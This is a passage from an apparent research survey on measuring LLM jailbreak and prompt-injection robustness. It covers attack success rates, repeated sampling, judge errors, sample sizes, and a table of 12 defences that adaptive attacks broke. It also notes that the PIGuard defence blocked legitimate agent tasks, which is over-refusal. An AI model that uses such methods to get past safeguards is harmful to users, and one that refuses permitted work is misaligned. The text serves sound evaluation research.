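The control dataset should contain the same number of refusals as the social data, as well as matching it in size, questions and the strength of the models that write the answers. In Yong and Bach's experiment, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals, so a few dozen extra refusals in one dataset could produce a difference that looks like an effect of social training.

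## Studies of the measurements themselves

Even with a suitable control, a comparison can fail because researchers count successful attacks in different ways. For example, four groups reported starting attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on WildJailbreak that differed by as much as 28 percentage points, more than many of the improvements credited to a training method.

### When two rates are comparable

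Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on requests beyond those in the test. They liken it to the survival rate in a medical trial, which doctors use to estimate the survival rate among future patients. Doctors would not compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one. Two attack success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate (conceptual coherence) and if each estimate is accurate (measurement validity).

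To define such a probability, researchers must specify what counts as a success, which harmful requests they care about, and what the attacker knows and may do. In practice, they use a judge to recognise successes and a list of prompts to represent the harmful requests.

Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests can include requests that are not clearly harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities, they found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly not violations. A model that answered all ten would have an attack success rate of 100% in that category. Such a list could put some socially trained models at a disadvantage. Stable Alignment rewards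 engaging answers as well as safe ones, and a model that answers harmless questions about awkward subjects would look less safe than one that refuses them.

### The number of attempts

If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, the chance is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392.

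Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method that searches for strings of text. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack drew 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the older method drew a single response. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is more effective.

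They also tested repetition alone by sending each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times without rewording it, using a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, the judge rated at least one response harmful. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single attempt with the same plain requests, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, but most of the sophisticated jailbreaks probably did no better than repeating the plain request.

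The formula applies to a single request. Requests differ in p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, so the overall rate for a test set after N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over its requests. Suppose that single attempts succeed 1% of the time on average against each of two models. On the first model, every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so the overall rate rises to 63% after 100 attempts. On the second, one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 1%.

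Real models fall between these extremes. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) repeatedly attacked five open models of up to 9 billion weights, in most tests using random alterations of 400 harmful requests. Biroli then fitted a statistical model of how difficulty varies between requests to at most 100 attempts, and it predicted the success rate after 10,000. Earlier researchers had described the growth in success with a power law, but Biroli found that the exponent changes as attempts accumulate. Under the statistical model, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls increasingly faster than a fixed power law predicts, so a power law fitted to a few attempts would underestimate the risk from many.

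Biroli's fitted values also imply that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. A request of median difficulty has a 6.4% chance of success per attempt against Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8% against Gemma 2 9B, so Gemma looks slightly more robust. For a request harder than 90% of the others, the chances per attempt are 0.6% against Llama and 2.0% against Gemma. After 100 attempts, the chances of at least one success are 43% and 87%, so Llama looks much more robust. Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack for each model, so these figures do not rank the two, but they do show that a success rate for one attempt can't be used in place of a rate after many.

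### The judge's mistakes

If a judge detects a share d of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the expected result is

measured rate = d × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 5% of responses are truly harmful, and that the judge detects 90% of these and flags 5% of the rest. The measured rate is

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25%

More than half of the apparent successes are false alarms. If new training then halves the true rate, from 5% to 2.5%, the measured rate falls by only 23%, to 7.1%.

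A judge's false alarms inflate the measured failure rate more when an attacker has many attempts. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each response, a model that never gives a harmful response would still appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, therefore recommend that people check the attacks that appear to succeed, especially when an attack samples many responses.

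In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 responses that the automatic judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four open models under five kinds of attack. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but it also notes that fewer responses received the higher harm ratings, which agrees with the counts. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of each request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

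The researchers then gave four other judges a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. The set contained only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged, so it included few plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The judges could therefore be more accurate in an ordinary test. Still, the result suggests that adding a second judge is a poor way to catch the first one's mistakes. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

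A judge's errors distort a comparison most when they differ between the models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both respond harmfully half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but it raises more false alarms on one model and misses more harmful responses from the other, so the measured rates of harmful responses are 60% and 46%.

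Training can cause such a difference by changing how a model writes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes to a response, such as to its style, could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. If 20% of the responses from each of two models are harmful, the judge might detect 90% of the first model's harmful responses but, because of a difference in style, only 66% of the second's. Without false alarms, it would then flag 18.0% of the first model's responses and 13.2% of the second's. Training would seem to have made the second model safer when it had only changed the model's style.

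Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on more than five million responses. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied by up to 24% across four models, all versions of Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning alone can therefore change which judge makes a model look safer. Social training seems especially likely to have this effect, because Stable Alignment and MATRIX both replace short refusals with fuller answers.

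### Small samples and small settings

An attack success rate of 10% on 200 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. The margin for a difference between two models is wider. If one model scores 10% and another 6%, each on its own sample of 200, the difference is 4 points with a margin of about 5, so it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, researchers need about 720 prompts per model. They often need fewer if both models receive the same prompts and the analysis compares their results prompt by prompt.

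Most safety tests are small. Beyer and colleagues report that commonly used collections have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. If an attack succeeds on four of 40 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 3% to 24%.

These margins cover only the choice of prompts. Two training runs on the same data can also produce models of different robustness, and a larger test set does not reveal this. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues averaged their main persuasion results over three training runs, whereas MAGIC reports a single result for each version when it compares frozen and learning attackers.

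Technical settings also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran the same text-search attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups, which differed in the conversation format, the numerical precision of the weights and the characters the attack could use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% without the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation. Differences like these, together with the use of different judges, could explain much of the 28-point gap between the four groups' results for this model.

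### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed list of attacks, or with a general attack program not adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers that adapted to each one. They used four approaches: an algorithm guided by the model's internal calculations, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model improves on earlier attempts, and a competition among human attackers. For each defence, they chose the approaches they considered most likely to work.

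Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%, and Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The table compares adaptive attacks with a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection on agents with tools. A dash marks defences that the researchers tested on other benchmarks. Except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, the AgentDojo results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro with each defence added.

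| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | – | 100% |
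| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Screens text for attacks | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text for attacks | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text for attacks | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text for attacks | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text makes a detector fail a secret task | – | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

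PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks usually succeeded against both. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the defences helped that model. Adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini without a defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting, which had made almost no difference to Gemini.

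PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its protection came from blocking useful work, as with over-refusal in a chat model.

The attackers in these results were well equipped. The search could query the system up to 800 times per case and received the screening programs' confidence scores. The reinforcement learning attacker had the methods section of each defence's paper. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a determined attacker could get through, not how much work it would take, but their data show some differences in effort. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 13 queries against Gemini without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the benchmarks differed.

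More than 500 people took part in the human competition. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the program had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Comparisons of training methods on static tests can be misleading. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Circuit Breakers resisted DAN jailbreaks better than Self-RedTeam did, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers.

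None of the 12 defences was a self-play method like Self-RedTeam. There is some reason to expect such methods to do better, because they work on a similar principle to one that succeeded in image recognition. Nasr and colleagues explain that training image models on a fixed set of attacks failed, while training that searched for new attacks as the model learned gave real protection, though only against the kinds of attack it used. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC also train against attacks that change as the model learns. But Data Sentinel's detector had also been trained to withstand an adapting opponent, and it failed in every case. Defences trained this way therefore still need to be tested against a stronger opponent than the one used in training.

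### Attacks borrowed from another model

Creating a separate attack for each model takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes reuse attacks computed on another model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested whether this works for optimised strings of text. They computed strings on some models, tried them on 13 open models with 25 harmful requests, and measured how much each string raised the attack success rate above the rate for the plain request.

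The strings transferred inconsistently. Some worked on several other models, but strings computed on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on Llama 2 13B Chat, and vice versa. Two other attack methods gave similar results. Earlier research had suggested that such strings transfer well. Meade and colleagues could reproduce most of those results on the models used in that research, and they attribute their different conclusion to testing a wider range of models.

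Resistance depended on how developers had trained a model. Six of the 13 had been trained for safety with preference optimisation, either RLHF or direct preference optimisation. Strings computed on other models had almost no effect on these six. Even strings computed on Llama 2 13B Chat itself raised its rate by an average of only four percentage points, or one more request in 25. The other seven had learned mainly by supervised fine-tuning. They refused many plain harmful requests, but strings overcame their refusals faster and more often. Most strings that worked on the original requests also worked on new ones from five other collections.

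This agrees with Lambert's view that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison isn't controlled. The two groups of models came from different developers, and several of the preference-optimised ones had been extensively red-teamed. The Stable Alignment paper compares methods with better controls and its results agree, though only for one format of attack. If that pattern is general, much of a socially trained model's robustness may come from learning from comparisons, which can be done without a simulated society.

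Resistance to optimised strings is also weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. Strings from other models hardly affected Llama 2 7B Chat, but it complied with 83% of requests when Chouldechova and colleagues simply repeated them. Some of those requests were not harmful, and the judge may have made mistakes, but the contrast is large. A test that borrows attacks from another model has the same weakness as any other static test, which is that a model can pass because the attacks don't suit it.

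### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Developers rarely disclose their pretraining data, so a researcher who fine-tunes Llama or Qwen cannot rule out that the model was already trained on the test prompts or discussions of them. But the researcher knows the fine-tuning data, and so can test the narrower claim that the effects of fine-tuning generalize beyond the examples it used.

Even this narrower claim fails if the test data overlap with the fine-tuning data. Beyer and colleagues report that a model trained against attacks looks more robust when researchers test it on the collection it was trained on, or a similar one, because it has learned patterns particular to that collection. They recommend fixed, separate sets for training and testing. By that standard, Self-RedTeam's results on DAN are stronger evidence than its results on WildJailbreak, the source of its training prompts.

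A control copy of the model helps when the pretraining data is unknown. If both copies start from the same weights, they had the same exposure to the test prompts in pretraining. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time before training, 25% after non-social training and 15% after social training. The 10-point gap between the trained copies cannot come from a difference in pretraining, though pretraining may still affect the size of the gap. A model pretrained on many explanations of a particular jailbreak may need only a few examples to start refusing it, and the same training might achieve less on an attack that nobody had written about.

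Researchers can reduce that risk with prompts written after the model's release. These cannot have been in its training data, although similar ones may have been. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new test sets regularly, perhaps every quarter, and testing in languages that safety training did not cover. Testing in those languages could show whether a given model's safety training carries over to them. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence from Meta that safety has to be taught separately in each language, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite evidence that refusals tend to carry over.

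### The social-training experiments side by side

The table compares the eight main experiments in which a model learned from, or together with, simulated partners or opponents.

| Method | Base model | Source of data | Non-social control | Test | Judge | Over-refusal tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Alignment | Alpaca 7B | Society of OpenAI models | Single agent, but not in the adversarial test | Static, one attack format | People | No |
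| MATRIX | Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored 30B | Scenes the model plays itself | Revision by fixed rules | Static, no jailbreaks | GPT-4, some people | No |
| SOTOPIA-π | Mistral 7B | GPT-4's conversations and its own | None | One violent scenario | People, word list | No |
| Persuasion-Balanced Training | Llama 3.1 70B, smaller models | Arguments between two small models | None | Persuasion towards wrong answers | Known answers | Only through accuracy |
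| Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5 3B to 14B, Llama 3.1 8B | Self-play | Fixed prompts | Static and adaptive | Mostly WildGuard | Yes |
| AdvGame | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Separate attacker | None, but one attacker that did not learn to jailbreak | Static and adaptive | GPT-4o | Yes |
| MAGIC | Qwen2.5 7B | Separate attacker | Plain requests | Static and adaptive | Qwen3Guard, some GPT-4o | Yes |
| WaltzRL | Llama 3.1 8B | Feedback from a partner | One model with the same reward | Static | Automatic | Yes |

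The experiments closest to Liu and colleagues' original proposal have the weakest tests. Stable Alignment, MATRIX and SOTOPIA-π used no adaptive jailbreaks and did not measure over-refusal directly. The methods with an opponent have much better tests, but they provide little evidence about learning norms in a society. Success rates from different rows cannot be ranked, because no two experiments share the same base model, control, test and judge.

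The entries for controls also hide differences. Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe their control in the main text as ordinary safety training on static attack data, but their appendix suggests that the model saw only plain requests. A control trained on attacks would be much harder to outperform. SOTOPIA-π's entry for judges covers only its safety scenario, because GPT-4 supplied the main scores for social skill.

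The most useful comparisons between methods come from the groups that re-tested Self-RedTeam alongside their own method. Each group used the same judge and tests for both methods, which removes several of these problems, though each knew its own method better.

### A fair comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether training on a simulated society makes an 8-billion-parameter model harder to jailbreak. They should first state the claim as a probability, such as the chance that a user gets harmful help with a request from a specified list within 100 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating the success criteria and the attacker's resources before anyone runs an attack.

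The researchers then train copies of the same base model on the society's discussions and on matched controls: a single model's answers; the society's drafts and final answers without the feedback; and, if the method uses an adapting opponent, that opponent's recorded prompts. Each version needs perhaps three to five training runs so that one lucky run does not determine the result.

The copies should face both static and adaptive attacks. The static tests should include whole families of attack absent from all the training data, and some prompts written after the base model's release. Adaptive attackers should then work on each copy separately, with the same budget and the same effort to exploit its particular weaknesses. Ideally, the people running these attacks would not have invented any of the methods or know which copy is which. The results should give the success rate after one, ten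 and 100 attempts, so that readers can see whether the ranking of the copies changes with the number of attempts.

About 1,000 harmful requests would give a margin of error of two percentage points on a rate of 10%. The researchers also need a similar number of harmless requests, including some that look like attacks. If the copies refuse different shares of these harmless requests, their attack success rates are not directly comparable. The researchers could vary the amount of refusal training and compare copies that refuse the same share of harmless requests, say 5%.

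Judging responses takes the most human work. Beyer and colleagues suggest that people check about 100 examples for each new method, which is enough to reveal a very inaccurate judge but too few to correct a low attack success rate for the judge's errors. In the earlier example, the measured rate was 9.25% and the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses. If the researchers had estimated that 5% from 100 harmless responses, the true attack success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 9%.

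For single attempts, having people check every flagged response is more accurate. At a measured rate of 9.25%, that means 92 or 93 responses per 1,000 requests. They should also check a random sample of the unflagged responses from each copy, because the judge may miss more harm in one style than in another. With 100 attempts per request, they can check the flagged responses to a request until they confirm a harmful one.

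Small research groups may not have the budget for all of this, but they can do it in stages. If the socially trained copy does no better than its non-social control on the static tests, at equal over-refusal, there is little reason to run adaptive attacks. If it does better, adaptive attacks are necessary, because PIGuard and MELON on Gemini also had perfect results against fixed attacks. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence does not prove it robust. The most a group could conclude is that the socially trained copy took more effort to break than an equally helpful control.
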